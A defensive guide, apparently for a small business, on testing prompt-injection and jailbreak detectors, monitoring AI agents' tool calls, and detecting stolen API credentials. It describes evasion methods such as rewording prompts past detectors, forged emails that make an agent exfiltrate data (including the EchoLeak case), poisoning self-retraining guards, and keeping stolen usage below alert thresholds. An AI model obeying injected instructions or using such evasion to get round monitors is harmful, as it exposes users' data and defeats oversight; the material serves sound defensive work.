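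None of these comparisons is a good substitute for an independent adaptive test. For Model Armor, a buyer can start with the 2025 results from Nasr and colleagues, who did not test Prompt Shields or Bedrock. For Prompt Shields, Mozilla.ai warns developers on its documentation page *azure prompt shields* that an independent 2025 evaluation found large evasion gaps under adaptive attacks. Microsoft and Google may have changed their filters since then. A buyer should discount any result that lacks a test date and the settings used, since a provider can update a hosted filter without the customer doing anything.

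### GuardrailAgent's adaptive test

Developers of new defences now often include an adaptive test, but some of these tests are weak. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a jailbreak defence in which one AI agent checks prompts and another checks responses. The first compares each prompt with about 2,400 known jailbreak prompts and with summaries of 30 research papers on jailbreaks. The second compares each response with about 900 earlier responses to successful jailbreaks.

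On attacks against ChatGLM3-6B, a model the researchers chose for its weak built-in safety, GuardrailAgent detected 93.9%, compared with 72.0% for Meta's Llama Guard 4. It flagged 1.6% of harmless prompts, while Llama Guard 4 flagged 0.1%. The stored material overlaps with the test because its 30 papers include those that introduced several of the attack methods used. GuardrailAgent's detection rate was lowest for PAIR and TAP, two methods that repeatedly revise a prompt based on the target model's responses. It detected 70% to 91% of these attacks, depending on the model under attack.

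The researchers ran two adaptive tests. In one, they added five fixed types of injected instruction to the jailbreak prompts to make the first agent unsure of its verdict. It still detected between 85.9% and 93.1% of the prompts. This is really another static test, because nobody revised the instructions after a failure.

In the other, a language model replaced words with synonyms for up to 20 rounds, stopping once a prompt no longer resembled the stored ones. Of 1,440 prompts, 232 got past that comparison, 48 got past the whole first agent and 20 produced a jailbreak, a success rate of 1.4%. The original prompts had succeeded 4.9% of the time. Chang and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that rewording a prompt to look unfamiliar may weaken the attack itself. But a real attacker would not swap a prompt for one that works less well. The rewriting targeted one component and ignored the final verdict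 and the target's answer, so the result is weak evidence of how the defence would hold up against an attacker who uses both.

A stronger test would give the search access to the final verdict, attack all the components together for several hundred attempts, and count a success only when the target model gives a harmful answer. GuardrailAgent may do well in such a test, but the 1.4% doesn't show that it would. At $0.006 to $0.009 per request, GuardrailAgent would also cost the shop $18,000 to $27,000 a month, and it takes 6.8 seconds on average to check a prompt.

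### How a buyer can run an adaptive test

The shop can test its own assistant on a copy that has the same settings but invented customers. It should first write down what counts as a successful attack, in terms a tester can check, such as obtaining the address of a customer other than the one logged in or sending a delivery note to an outside email address. A goal like "jailbreak the assistant" is too vague.

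The plan should then state what the attacker knows and sees. Nasr and colleagues recommend telling human testers about every defence in the system. The shop could show one group the detector's verdicts and scores, and another only what a customer would see. The first group's results help show whether the defence can be broken, while the second's give a better idea of how hard it is to break from outside. For indirect injection, testers should put their text in an email or document and see only what reaches them afterwards.

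Each goal needs a fixed budget of attempts, large enough for a slow attack to succeed. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports attack campaigns of 500 rounds. The strongest of the defences that relied on the model's own behaviour held for 247 to 277 rounds and then failed almost completely. A test that ended after 200 rounds would have missed that failure. An output filter in the same study leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks, so the shop should include its response filter in the test.

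With 20 goals and 800 attempts at each, the shop would make at most 16,000 requests, about a sixth of its normal daily traffic. It should report how many goals the testers reached and how many attempts each took. Twenty goals give only a rough estimate. If the testers reached none of them, the true share of similar goals they could reach might be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level.

The shop should run the same search with the detector switched off. Without this comparison, it can't tell whether the detector or the model stopped an attack, as the GPT-5 Mini results show. It may also find that the detector mostly delays attackers. The delay has some value in a support chat, where staff can close the session of someone who keeps triggering alerts.

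Human testers should attack the detector alongside the automated search, spending equal time on each goal so that the results are comparable. Their skill matters more than their number. In Anthropic's tests of Constitutional Classifiers++, experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks that its participants had missed. A small company could hire one or two experienced testers and involve its support staff, who know which customer requests the assistant tends to grant too easily.

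#### False positives at the same threshold

A detector that blocks everything would pass any attack test, so the shop also has to measure false positives, at the same threshold it used in the attack tests. In the comparison by Waibl and colleagues, the commercial detector Lakera Guard caught 95.3% of jailbreaks but flagged 81.9% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak. Few customers write that way, so the shop needs to measure the false positive rate on its own traffic. It should also check that the assistant can complete ordinary tasks with the detector running, since a detector can interrupt a task by flagging a harmless document.

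Some companies can't let staff read customers' prompts. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) proposes a partial solution, in which a language model receives each prompt and the guardrail's verdict, and judges whether the verdict is correct. The model learns from labelled public examples, so nobody has to read the private prompts. The Microsoft researchers tested this on 13 data sets, using three open guardrails whose own accuracy averaged between 58% and 69%. The best method judged between 79% and 84% of verdicts correctly. When privacy rules also kept the prompt from the model, leaving only a scrambled numerical representation, the method was barely better than assuming every verdict was right. Results also varied sharply between data sets. A clinic could use such a model to notice that its guardrail is getting worse, but not to measure a false positive rate of 0.05%.

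#### Checking successes and repeating the test

People should check every apparent success and a sample of the failures. Nasr and colleagues found that automated attackers sometimes learned to score highly without achieving the goal, and that language models can grade unreliably. In their contest for human attackers, judges had to settle appeals because the automatic scoring sometimes failed. The shop should check the outgoing email and the database log as well as the assistant's reply.

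As with the alert tests, the shop should repeat the adaptive test after every change to the system, and at regular intervals in case the provider has updated a filter. It can start by replaying the attacks that worked last time, which quickly shows whether an old weakness has come back. Because this replay is a static test, the shop then has to search for new attacks. For each run, it should record the date, the settings and any version number the provider gives, or it won't be able to explain why the results changed.

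### Retraining on new attacks

A company that finds a successful attack can add it to the detector's training data. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, tried to automate this for chatbots like the one run by Transurban, a toll-road company. They first disguised 100 harmful requests with three known jailbreak techniques. Llama Guard caught 72% of the plain requests but only 50%, 20% and 12% of the disguised ones, depending on the technique.

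AdaptiveGuard is a small classifier that also measures how unusual each prompt is. It turns the prompt into a list of numbers and calculates its distance from the average safe prompt and the average unsafe one in its training data, adjusting for how widely the training prompts vary. If both distances exceed a limit that 99% of training prompts fall below, AdaptiveGuard treats the prompt as a possible new attack and retrains a small set of its parameters.

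The classifier found about 95% of 1,050 prompts from ten known types of jailbreak. Yang and colleagues then trained it on each type, one prompt at a time, and tested it on 50 other prompts of that type. It reached its best detection rate after a median of two updates, though the hardest type took 38. Its performance on ordinary prompts hardly changed. When one classifier learned all ten types in sequence, it caught every test prompt of each type immediately after training on that type. The published results don't show whether it could still catch the first type after learning the tenth.

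The experiment makes retraining look easier than it would be in practice. Every prompt used for the updates was a real jailbreak, whereas a live service also receives unusual prompts that are harmless. The published precision and recall imply that AdaptiveGuard marked about 3.5% of ordinary test prompts as unusual. At the shop, that would be about 3,500 requests a day, nearly all from honest customers, and someone would have to label them before they could safely be used for training. One of the ten attack types used Zulu, and the tests included no harmless Zulu prompts, so a classifier could have scored well by learning to block the language, a serious fault in a support chat.

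Automatic updates also give attackers some influence over the detector. An attacker could send many strange but harmless messages until the detector began to block similar ones from real customers. A person should therefore approve new training examples, and the company should keep the detector's previous version in case the false positive rate rises.

AdaptiveGuard also depends on new attacks looking unusual. The injections that read like workplace instructions may fall well within the normal range, so they would not trigger an update. GuardrailAgent learns by storing prompts that its first agent missed and its second agent caught, so it learns nothing from an attack that both agents miss.

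Developers can also generate new attacks instead of waiting for them. Nasr and colleagues point out that in image recognition, training produced meaningful robustness only when it included a continuing search for new attacks, and only against the kinds of attack it searched for. *DARWIN* (2026) applies a similar idea to jailbreaks, with an evolving attacker and a guard model developed alongside it. The attacker got 97% to nearly 100% of harmful requests past two existing guard models, after an average of three to nine attempts. The paper compares the new guard with others on nine fixed collections of harmful prompts, so a buyer would still need to search for new attacks that get past the new guard.

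## Watching what AI agents do with their tools

The delivery company's email reads the same whether it is genuine or forged, so a detector that checks only the text can't tell the difference. The assistant's next action is easier to judge. If the employee asked for a summary and the assistant tries to email a customer's delivery note to an outside address, the action doesn't fit the request, however ordinary the incoming email sounds. Injections are also more dangerous when the AI has tools. An injection can bias what a summariser writes, as Microsoft (2026) points out, but it can make an agent take actions such as sending that delivery note.

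### Three places to catch a hijacked assistant

Suppose a forged email has hijacked the shop's assistant, which can send email and run small programs to analyse sales. The assistant tries to send the delivery note to the attacker. It then starts a program that searches its machine for keys, and the attacker uses a stolen key on another computer. A detector could notice the proposed tool call, the program or the misuse of the assistant's identity.

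#### The proposed tool call

A tool call names the tool and gives details such as an email's recipient and attachment. A detector can compare these with the user's request, with past behaviour or with a fixed rule. Comparing the call with the request takes judgement, usually by a language model, which can be wrong. Comparing it with past behaviour won't help identify a suspicious recipient if the assistant sends delivery notes to new addresses every day. A fixed rule catches only the problems that someone foresaw.

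Microsoft's alert for anomalous tool invocation fires when an application tries to use a tool in a way that departs from its expected behaviour. The alert doesn't stop the call, and Microsoft rates its severity as Low, so the call may take effect long before anyone reads the alert.

A second Microsoft alert, in preview and rated High, triggers when an agent gives a user a known phishing link that came from one of its tools. The alert is only for agents on Foundry. The forged email contains no link, so it would not trigger this alert.

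#### Programs on the agent's machine

Google's alerts about programs on its Agent Runtime rely on a "watcher" process that collects information while an agent runs, according to Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview*. The service compares this information with lists of malicious software and known attack behaviour. It also uses a language-processing model to examine scripts, so it can recognise some malicious code that isn't on any list.

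In the shop's case, an alert could be triggered by the search for keys, an unexpected shell (a program that runs typed commands) or a connection that lets an outsider control the machine. These detectors, all in preview, report a program after it has started. The monitoring software can also take up to a minute to begin collecting information, so it might miss an attack in the first seconds of an agent's run. If the assistant only sends the delivery note, it starts no suspicious program, so these detectors have nothing to report.

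Amazon's coverage depends on where the agent runs. GuardDuty's Runtime Monitoring tracks programs, file access and network connections on rented machines and two of Amazon's container services, according to AWS's *How it works*. AgentCore isn't on that list, and GuardDuty AI Protection has no alert for tool use. According to AWS, a separate plan, Lambda Protection, can report suspicious network activity related to Bedrock agents, such as contact with an attacker's server.

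#### The agent's identity

Once the attacker uses the stolen key elsewhere, monitoring the assistant's tool calls can no longer detect the attack. Google has an alert for when an agent's credentials are used outside Google Cloud. The alert amounts to a fixed rule about where the credentials belong, so it needs no record of past behaviour. However, it fires only after the key has been stolen, and an attacker using a rented machine inside Google Cloud would presumably not trigger it.

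Other Google alerts are meant to detect misuse of an agent's identity while the agent is running. One reports when an agent looks up its own permissions, and Google Cloud rates it Low if the request was authorised and High if it wasn't. Another, rated High, reports that an agent has copied data from BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, to a table outside the organisation, but the data has already left by the time the alert appears.

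These alerts are more useful if each agent has its own identity. If an assistant borrows an employee's permissions, it's hard to tell from the log whether the assistant or the employee read a file. At its 2026 conference, AWS announced IAM for Agents, which gives every agent and sub-agent a verifiable identity, according to ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026).

The table shows what each detector compares an action with and when the detector acts. It includes the Microsoft and Amazon products that can block a call.

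| Detector | Compares the action with | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft real-time protection | The request, earlier steps and known threats | Before the tool runs |
| Amazon AgentCore Policy | Fixed rules | Before the tool runs |
| Microsoft anomalous tool alert | The application's expected behaviour | After the attempted call |
| Microsoft tool output alert | Known phishing links | After the tool has returned the link |
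| Google program alerts | Known malicious software and suspicious behaviour | After the program starts |
| Google credential alert | A rule about where credentials may appear | After someone uses them elsewhere |

### Blocking a tool call before it runs

Microsoft Defender can block tool calls by agents built in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making agents with little or no programming. According to Microsoft (2026), the agent contacts Defender before each action and sends details of the planned action, the results of earlier steps and information about the user. Defender then allows or blocks the action. In one of Microsoft's examples, an email to a finance agent contains an invoice and hidden instructions to search for sensitive information and send it to the attacker. Defender blocks the search, so the agent never has the information to send. Microsoft gives no detection or false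 positive rates for this protection.

The set-up needs two administrators, one for Defender and one for Power Platform, the Microsoft service that includes Copilot Studio. Microsoft's *Protect your environment in real-time during agent runtime* warns that if the Microsoft 365 connector is missing, Defender still blocks suspicious actions but its portal shows no alerts. The shop's staff would then hear only that the assistant had stopped working. Microsoft says companies can also connect another vendor's monitor or one they built themselves.

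Defender's blocking also covers other agents enrolled in Agent 365, though this protection is still in preview. Enrolled Foundry agents get the basic blocking, but the extra detections Microsoft lists for Foundry only raise alerts.

Amazon's equivalent is AgentCore Policy, generally available since March 2026. Agents reach their tools through a gateway, which checks every request against the customer's rules. Amazon gives the example of a rule that blocks refunds above $1,000. Customers can write a rule in ordinary English, and the service translates it into Cedar, a language for access rules. They can also have the gateway log its decisions without enforcing them, which Amazon recommends for testing. The gateway checks only the requests that pass through it, so the shop should make sure its assistant can't reach a tool by another route.

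A rule about refunds checks one action at a time, but some attacks combine actions that are each acceptable on their own, such as reading a customer's record and then emailing a stranger. AWS has since added rules about sequences of actions, which it describes in *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action*.

In December 2026 AWS released a preview of Greenlight, which drafts such rules from a company's procedures and tool logs, then uses mathematical logic to look for contradictions and for ways the agent could reach resources it should not. Before accepting a change, a team can see which past calls the new rule would have blocked, according to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026). The mathematics covers only the rules and systems that the company has described. Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany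 kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí* explains that proving the agent stays within its rules does not show that they are the right rules.

Google's platform includes Agent Policy, a product that enforces rules on agents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform*. The Google alerts described above only report problems.

### How well monitors recognise harmful actions

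In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested whether monitors do better when they judge an agent's actions. The benchmark has about 6,200 transcripts of agents at work and covers two threats. In one, a user splits a harmful task into harmless-looking requests within a single conversation, rather than across several accounts. The other is indirect prompt injection through a tool result. The language model Gemma 4 wrote the agents' actions and simulated their tools.

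The researchers tested 17 monitor configurations. Most were language models that read a transcript as it grew and gave suspicion scores from 1 to 10. The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the same measure as the AUROC used for text detectors, applied to transcripts. The table shows three monitors based on Gemma 4. The last two columns give the share of harmful transcripts in which the monitor raised its first flag at the right time, with false positives limited to 10%.

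| Monitor | AUC, split task | AUC, injection | Well-timed flags, split task | Well-timed flags, injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges the content of the conversation | 0.96 | 0.52 | 17% | Could not meet the limit |
| Judges the agent's current action | 0.95 | 0.99 | 43% | 95% |
| Extracts relevant passages, then judges them | 0.95 | 0.99 | 50% | 90% |

The first two monitors read the same text and differ mainly in what they look for. The content monitor did little better than chance on injections, largely because the researchers defined a harmless transcript as one containing an injection that the agent ignored. A monitor that looks for malicious content therefore finds it in both harmful and harmless transcripts. Even at its strictest threshold, the content monitor flagged 63% of the transcripts in which the agent had behaved correctly.

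The 0.52 therefore doesn't show that the content monitor overlooked the attacks. A security team would probably want to know about a failed injection. But if the monitor blocked the assistant each time this happened, anyone could interrupt the shop's work by sending a malicious email that the assistant would have ignored.

#### Why the timing scores were lower

A flag counted as well timed if it came between the agent's first commitment to something harmful and the tool call that completed the attack. At message 25 of one transcript, the agent commits to sending a phishing email, and at message 68 it mails the stolen data to the attacker. A flag at message 71 is too late to prevent the theft, while one at message 1 interrupts the agent before it has done anything wrong.

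On split tasks, nearly all the badly timed flags were early. Monitors often flagged preparatory steps that did no direct harm, and the content monitor tended to flag the user's message just before the agent's first harmful step. When the researchers allowed flags up to four messages early, the share of well-timed flags rose by 14 to 27 percentage points. Flags were easier to time on injections because the agent's first harmful step usually came soon after the malicious tool result.

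The timing score counts an early flag as a failure, just like a missed attack, but the two have very different consequences for the shop. An early flag may prevent the harm if it sends the conversation to an employee, but if it ends the conversation, it may stop a customer with a legitimate request. The low scores are better evidence that monitors flag too early than that they miss attacks.

The researchers cut some transcripts at the first harmful step and replaced that step with a refusal. On most models, monitors that judged actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these transcripts, so they were reacting partly to the subject of the conversation.

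The 10% false positive limit is also far too high for a busy service, which would have to review one in ten harmless conversations. The transcripts are fixed and use a single style of injection, so the results don't show how well the monitors would perform against an adaptive attacker.

### The 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot

CVE-2025-32711 (EchoLeak) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's email and documents. Researchers at Aim Security showed that an outsider could send an email that made Copilot retrieve other internal data and include it in a request the outsider could observe, without the victim clicking anything. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft fixed it and reported no known attacks on customers, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise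 in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, gives the flaw's publication date as 11 June 2025.

The useful evidence of the attack was that Copilot gathered data unrelated to the email and then sent it out. Alerts for stolen keys or malware would not have triggered, because the attack used no stolen key and did not require a malicious program on the victim's computer. A monitor that checked only obvious tools, such as the one for sending email, could have missed a request that left by another route.

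A company may not be able to see that request. In a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research, which OpenAI fixed in August 2025, the data left from OpenAI's servers, so neither the victim's browser nor the company's own security software could record it. Customers who use finished products like these depend on the provider to watch outgoing requests.

### Limiting permissions and asking for confirmation

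The Copilot attack needed access to internal data and a way to send it out. Removing either would have stopped it, even if no detector had recognised the email. Restricting permissions has this advantage over detection in general, because an assistant that can't email strangers can't do so however the attack is worded. However, it also can't email them when an employee has a good reason to.

Microsoft advises companies to enable only the tools an agent needs and to require human approval for actions such as sharing data externally or changing accounts. Google has a preview feature that finds agents with excessive permissions, which could help the shop notice access that its assistant no longer uses.

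Instead of banning the task, the shop could allow its assistant to send delivery notes only to addresses in its supplier records, never to an address supplied in a message. The assistant could then answer both the genuine and the forged email, because the note would go to the real delivery company either way. The rule would fail if the attacker controlled a mailbox listed in those records.

Confirmation suits actions that are too varied for a rule. Suppose the assistant sends 2,000 emails a day, 40 of them to addresses outside the shop's records. At 30 seconds each, approving every email would take nearly 17 hours a day, and approving the 40 would take 20 minutes. AWS chief executive Matt Garman has said that many companies still approve each of their agents' actions individually, which limits the agents' usefulness (inside-it.ch, *AWS will KI-Agenten von der Leine lassen*). An employee who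 approves hundreds of requests a day may also stop reading them. Confirmation requests should therefore be rare and show the actual recipient and attachment instead of the assistant's description of them.

Detection is still necessary for actions that the assistant must be allowed to take. An assistant that helps employees with orders must read customers' records, and a simple permission can't distinguish a useful lookup from one prompted by a forged email. The shop should also raise an alert when a rule blocks a call. If the assistant keeps trying to send delivery notes to a stranger, staff need to find the message that caused it before another assistant with looser permissions reads it.

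## Detecting and containing stolen credentials and runaway usage

A thief who copies the API key used by the shop's assistant can call the model directly, so detectors for stolen credentials must use the provider's records of each call.

### How thieves use and sell stolen access

Some thieves only want to use a model at someone else's expense. Dark Reading's *LLM Hijackers Quickly Incorporate DeepSeek API Keys* describes people using stolen access to make sexual images, write school essays and get around national bans on ChatGPT. Criminal and state-linked groups also break into company servers and run their own models there, according to LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times report. This theft appears on the bill as computing time, so a detector that counts model calls will miss it.

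Other thieves sell the access. Their customers connect to a proxy, a server that forwards requests to the model under a stolen key. LB.ua reports discounts of up to 97%, and some sellers promise a free replacement if the provider blocks an account. The average price of AI accounts on underground forums more than doubled in 2026, according to ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度*. Jamie Collier of Google's threat intelligence group said criminals pay little for an individual's account but will pay for a company's, according to Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem* (2026).

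A stolen credential also hides who wrote the prompts, because the provider's records attribute them to the company it was stolen from. That company may then have to explain content that nobody there requested.

### Documented thefts since 2024

Researchers at the security company Sysdig coined the term LLMjacking in May 2024. In *LLMjacking*, Brucato (2024) described thieves who took cloud credentials from a vulnerable web server and had a script for testing credentials on ten AI services. He estimated that such a theft could cost a victim $46,080 a day in the worst case, if the thieves used the full quota of 500,000 tokens a minute in each of four regions. At an average of $0.016 per 1,000 tokens, each region would cost $8 a minute, or $11,520 a day.

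Microsoft discovered in late July 2024 that outsiders were using its customers' Azure OpenAI keys to generate illicit content, according to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*. The group, which Microsoft calls Storm-2139, had collected the keys from public sources. Some members wrote the tools, others sold access, and the buyers made sexual images, often of celebrities. Microsoft sued ten unidentified people that December and seized a website the group relied on. In February 2025 it named four defendants in *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*, which gives no figure for the customers' losses. Microsoft's complaint also mentions what appear to be stolen Google keys, so the thefts probably affected more than one cloud.

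In 2026, actual bills exceeded Brucato's estimate. Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* describes a team of three developers in Mexico who normally paid about $180 a month for AI services. In February, someone used their key for two days and ran up a bill of $82,314.44. The account comes from one of the developers, who said Google had not offered to reduce the bill. Google replied that customers are responsible for securing their own credentials.

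A larger theft the next month went unnoticed for longer. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, reports that one of its researchers put an app online with a flaw that silently disabled the login. A thief obtained an API key through the app and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. The model's developer had given METR the credits for free.

Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, found the highest losses. In some cases, charges passed $100,000 in a single day or reached $1 million before the thieves lost access, Help Net Security reports. The victims were in finance, retail, technology and transport.

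Thieves also search automatically for AI services left open. Between December 2025 and January 2026, decoy systems run by Pillar Security recorded 35,000 attack sessions, an average of 972 a day, according to Techzine.

### How a usage baseline works

GuardDuty keeps a usage baseline for each identity and another for the whole AWS account. These baselines cover the API, model, client software and source address of each call. According to AWS, they also include the organisation that runs the source network. A new address is less suspicious if it belongs to an employee's usual internet provider than if it belongs to an unfamiliar hosting company.

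GuardDuty also records the average number of input and output tokens. AWS doesn't say what counts as the second unusual signal that a cost harvesting alert requires.

Besides its two wallet attack alerts, Microsoft has an access alert that takes into account changes in authentication method, such as when an application that has always used temporary tokens switches to a key. Its alerts for known bad addresses and client software need no baseline, so they can work from the first day, but they miss a thief whose address is not yet listed.

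Microsoft compares usage volume with the history of the AI resource, which several applications may share, so misuse of a key stolen from a small application could go unnoticed on a busy resource. Giving each application its own resource, or at least its own identity, makes unusual use easier to see.

Resold access produces a recognisable pattern of requests. In the May 2026 case in which an intruder sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes, most of the traffic probably came from a reseller's customers. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) describes requests that varied widely in length, went to many models in many regions and produced many kinds of error. Some very short requests, mostly to one large model in one region, probably checked that the service still worked. The shop's assistant uses one model in one region, so this mixture would stand out even at low volume.

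### A worked example

The shop's assistant uses 100 million tokens a day. Suppose its model costs $2 per million tokens, so a normal day costs $200. Between 3 and 4 a.m., the assistant averages 1 million tokens, with a standard deviation (a measure of the usual variation) of 200,000. In its busiest hour, in the afternoon, it averages 10 million, with a standard deviation of 1 million. The shop sets the threshold four standard deviations above each hour's average, which gives 1.8 million tokens at night and 14 million in the afternoon.

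At 3 a.m., a thief with the assistant's key starts sending 2 million tokens a minute to a more expensive model, at $20 per million. This costs $40 a minute, so the hour's total passes the threshold within the first minute. The final bill depends mostly on how soon someone disables the key.

| When the shop disables the key | Duration of the theft | Stolen tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| After an alert wakes the person on call | 45 minutes | 90 million | $1,800 |
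| When staff arrive at 9 a.m. | 6 hours | 720 million | $14,400 |
| After a check of daily totals at midnight | 21 hours | 2.5 billion | $50,400 |
| After the monthly invoice | 30 days | 86.4 billion | $1,728,000 |

If the shop keeps Amazon's default severity of Low, the alert may not wake anyone, and the second row then applies to the shop. Google has a billing tool that compares each project's daily costs with its past costs and lists the three items that contributed most to an increase, as IT Brief UK reported in July 2026. The tool helps against slow thefts, but a daily comparison comes too late for one that costs $100,000 a day.

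If the shop's hourly volume followed a bell curve, it would cross the threshold by chance about once in three and a half years. Real traffic is less regular, and on the first day of a sale, customers might push the assistant to 16 million tokens in an hour and cause a false alert. Amazon's requirement for a second signal helps avoid this, because the extra calls come from the usual address and software and go to the usual model.

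The same requirement can make cost harvesting through the shop's own support chat harder to detect. Those calls also come from the assistant's usual address and software, so their volume may be the only unusual thing about them. Microsoft's alert for identical requests may catch a crude attack of this type. Limiting the number and length of messages each customer can send would reduce the damage even if no alert appears.

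### Warning signs in the control plane

Thieves often have to change settings before they can use many tokens, or they try to find out what the victim can see. The thieves Brucato described checked whether the victim was logging prompts. Their proxy software rejects AWS keys with logging switched on, according to its developers. Keeping logging on therefore helps investigators and may also deter some resellers. An unfamiliar identity reading the logging settings gives staff an earlier warning than someone switching logging off.

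In several of Mandiant's cases, the victim's AI services were off when intruders broke in, and the intruders turned them on. If nobody is supposed to use AI in a project, a company can write a simple rule that requires an immediate call to the project's owner whenever an AI service is activated there. ITmedia reports that another intruder applied for a larger quota of graphics processors.

Google Cloud's *Initial Access* describes alerts for dormant service accounts, which it defines as those inactive for more than 180 days, so an account last active five months ago wouldn't count. Google Cloud's *Persistence* describes a related alert for administrative activity that an identity has never performed before or hasn't performed for a long time.

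Failed calls can also be an early sign of stolen credentials. Sysdig's detection rule flags requests to Bedrock that end in a validation error, because thieves used such errors to learn whether a model was available. Developers' mistakes cause the same errors, so the rule is most useful for a finished application that rarely produces them. Datadog's *Azure AI models listed directly through API* describes a rule, still in beta, that flags requests for a list of available models.

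| Event | What a thief may want | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt logging checked or switched off | To keep the prompts from the victim | An audit or a migration |
| Guardrail removed | Answers that the guardrail would block | Replacement by a newer guardrail |
| Dormant account active again | A credential that nobody watches | An annual report |
| AI service switched on | Access to its models | A new project |
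| Larger quota requested | More use to sell | A product launch |
| Models listed through the API | To learn what the credential can reach | A developer choosing a model |

Most of these events are harmless on their own. Two or three from the same identity within an hour are much harder to explain, especially after a login from a new location. The shop can ask administrators to record planned changes in advance, so that whoever receives an alert can check it against the record in a minute or two.

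### Where usage detection fails

According to TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage*, one intruder got around rate limits by repeatedly creating service accounts and deleting them after a short time. Each account would be too new to have a usage baseline of its own, but GuardDuty's baseline for the whole AWS account could still reveal the extra traffic, and an alert for new service accounts could reveal the method.

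A company that has just switched on detection has the same problem for the first week or two. If a thief is already using a key when detection starts, the stolen traffic may become part of the baseline, so the company should check earlier bills and call records before accepting the baseline as normal.

Legitimate changes can look like theft. Microsoft says that valid requests may trigger its access alert if they differ sharply from earlier ones. A new version of the assistant could change the client software, the model and the request volume on the same day. Staff who expect the launch can check whether the new traffic matches it, but they should leave the alert on that week because a thief could use the key then too.

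METR's evaluations use many tokens at irregular times and often produce spurious rate-limit errors, so staff had learned to ignore these errors. Its internal dashboard also didn't show rate-limited requests to everyone, and because the credits were free, the theft didn't show up as a growing bill. METR has since set up monitoring for unusual key use and worked to remove alerts that were only noise. A company with free credits could still monitor what its tokens would cost at list price.

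Careful thieves keep their usage within the normal range. In the worked example, someone who took 2 million tokens an hour during the ten busiest hours would probably stay below the threshold. On the $20 model, those 20 million tokens add $400 a day and triple the shop's bill, so a cost threshold would catch the theft even if a token threshold missed it. On the shop's own $2 model, they add only $40 a day. Resellers can combine many such small thefts. A reseller who needed a billion tokens a day could take 20 million from each of 50 victims. Dark Reading describes a proxy with 55 keys for DeepSeek's models alone, whose operators could spread the load to avoid raising alarms.

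Thieves also test stolen keys with very small requests. According to Help Net Security, one group collected keys from GitHub, a site where developers share code, and kept its tests too small to trigger the victims' alerts. A volume alert won't catch such a request, but an alert for requests from a new address might.

Even an accurate alert can come too late. The eight-hour theft that cost one victim nearly $1 million ran up roughly $2,000 a minute. At that rate, if an alert takes ten minutes to appear and staff take another twenty to respond, the victim loses about $60,000.

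### Containment in order

The shop needs to know in advance who may disable the assistant's key at night and how to replace it. The steps below stop the spending first and leave the slower investigation for later.

1. Revoke the credential. If the assistant depends on the stolen key, staff can issue a new key, move the assistant to it and disable the old one. At $40 a minute, a ten-minute changeover costs $400. If they can't finish that quickly, they should disable the old key at once and accept a short outage. They also have to end any temporary sessions, because temporary credentials like those in CrowdStrike's case can keep working after staff disable the original key.

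2. Restrict who may call which model. The new key should work only for the assistant's own model, in the region where the shop uses it. AWS lists eight separate permissions for calling models through Bedrock and SageMaker, so a rule that covers only the best-known one leaves other routes open. An organisation-wide policy can deny model calls in accounts that have no need for them.

3. Apply quotas and budget actions. These limit the loss if the thief has a second credential. AWS Budgets can attach a restrictive access policy when spending passes a set amount. An ordinary budget alert only sends a message, and someone still has to read it.

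4. Review the logs. Staff should start well before the first alert, because the thief may have tested the key days earlier. They need to find the first unfamiliar call, every model and region involved, and any prompts that the shop's log contains. They should also check for access to other data. In one of Mandiant's cases, the intruder searched a data warehouse for administrators' passwords and sensitive columns. METR copied the affected machine's disk before wiping anything, which kept the evidence for its investigators.

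5. Look for other access. Intruders have created extra accounts, including one disguised as an internal tool for reducing bills. ITmedia describes a service account with editing rights whose key the intruder exported, and METR's intruder installed a separate means of logging in to the researcher's machine. Replacing only the API key would have left both intruders with a way back. Staff should replace every credential that the compromised machine or account could read, and then watch for renewed attempts.

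The shop should tell the provider as soon as the key is disabled, because the provider may be able to see related activity in other accounts. It should also ask about the charges, although the Mexican developers' experience suggests it can't count on a refund.

### Limits that work without detection

A quota applies to every call, so it can limit a theft that no detector has noticed. The assistant uses about 167,000 tokens a minute in its busiest hour. The shop could set a quota of 400,000 a minute, which leaves room for extra traffic during a sale. If the key works only for the $2 model, a thief and the shop together can spend at most 80 cents a minute, or $1,152 a day. If the key also worked for the $20 model, the maximum would be $11,520 a day. With neither limit, the thief in the worked example spent $57,600 a day.

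Brucato points out that a thief who uses up the quota also blocks the victim's own requests. The shop may first learn of a theft when its support chat stops working. A quota also offers no protection if the thief can use the stolen identity to request a larger one, so only a few administrators, and never the assistant, should have permission to do that.

A spending limit restricts total spending rather than the rate of use. Google's "spend caps" pause a service when its monthly cost reaches an amount the customer chooses, and notify administrators at 50%, 80% and 100% of that amount. According to Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*, each cap covers one service in one project, and only four services are eligible. The Gemini API is one of them, but rented machines are not, so a cap on model calls wouldn't stop an intruder who rents graphics processors at the victim's expense.

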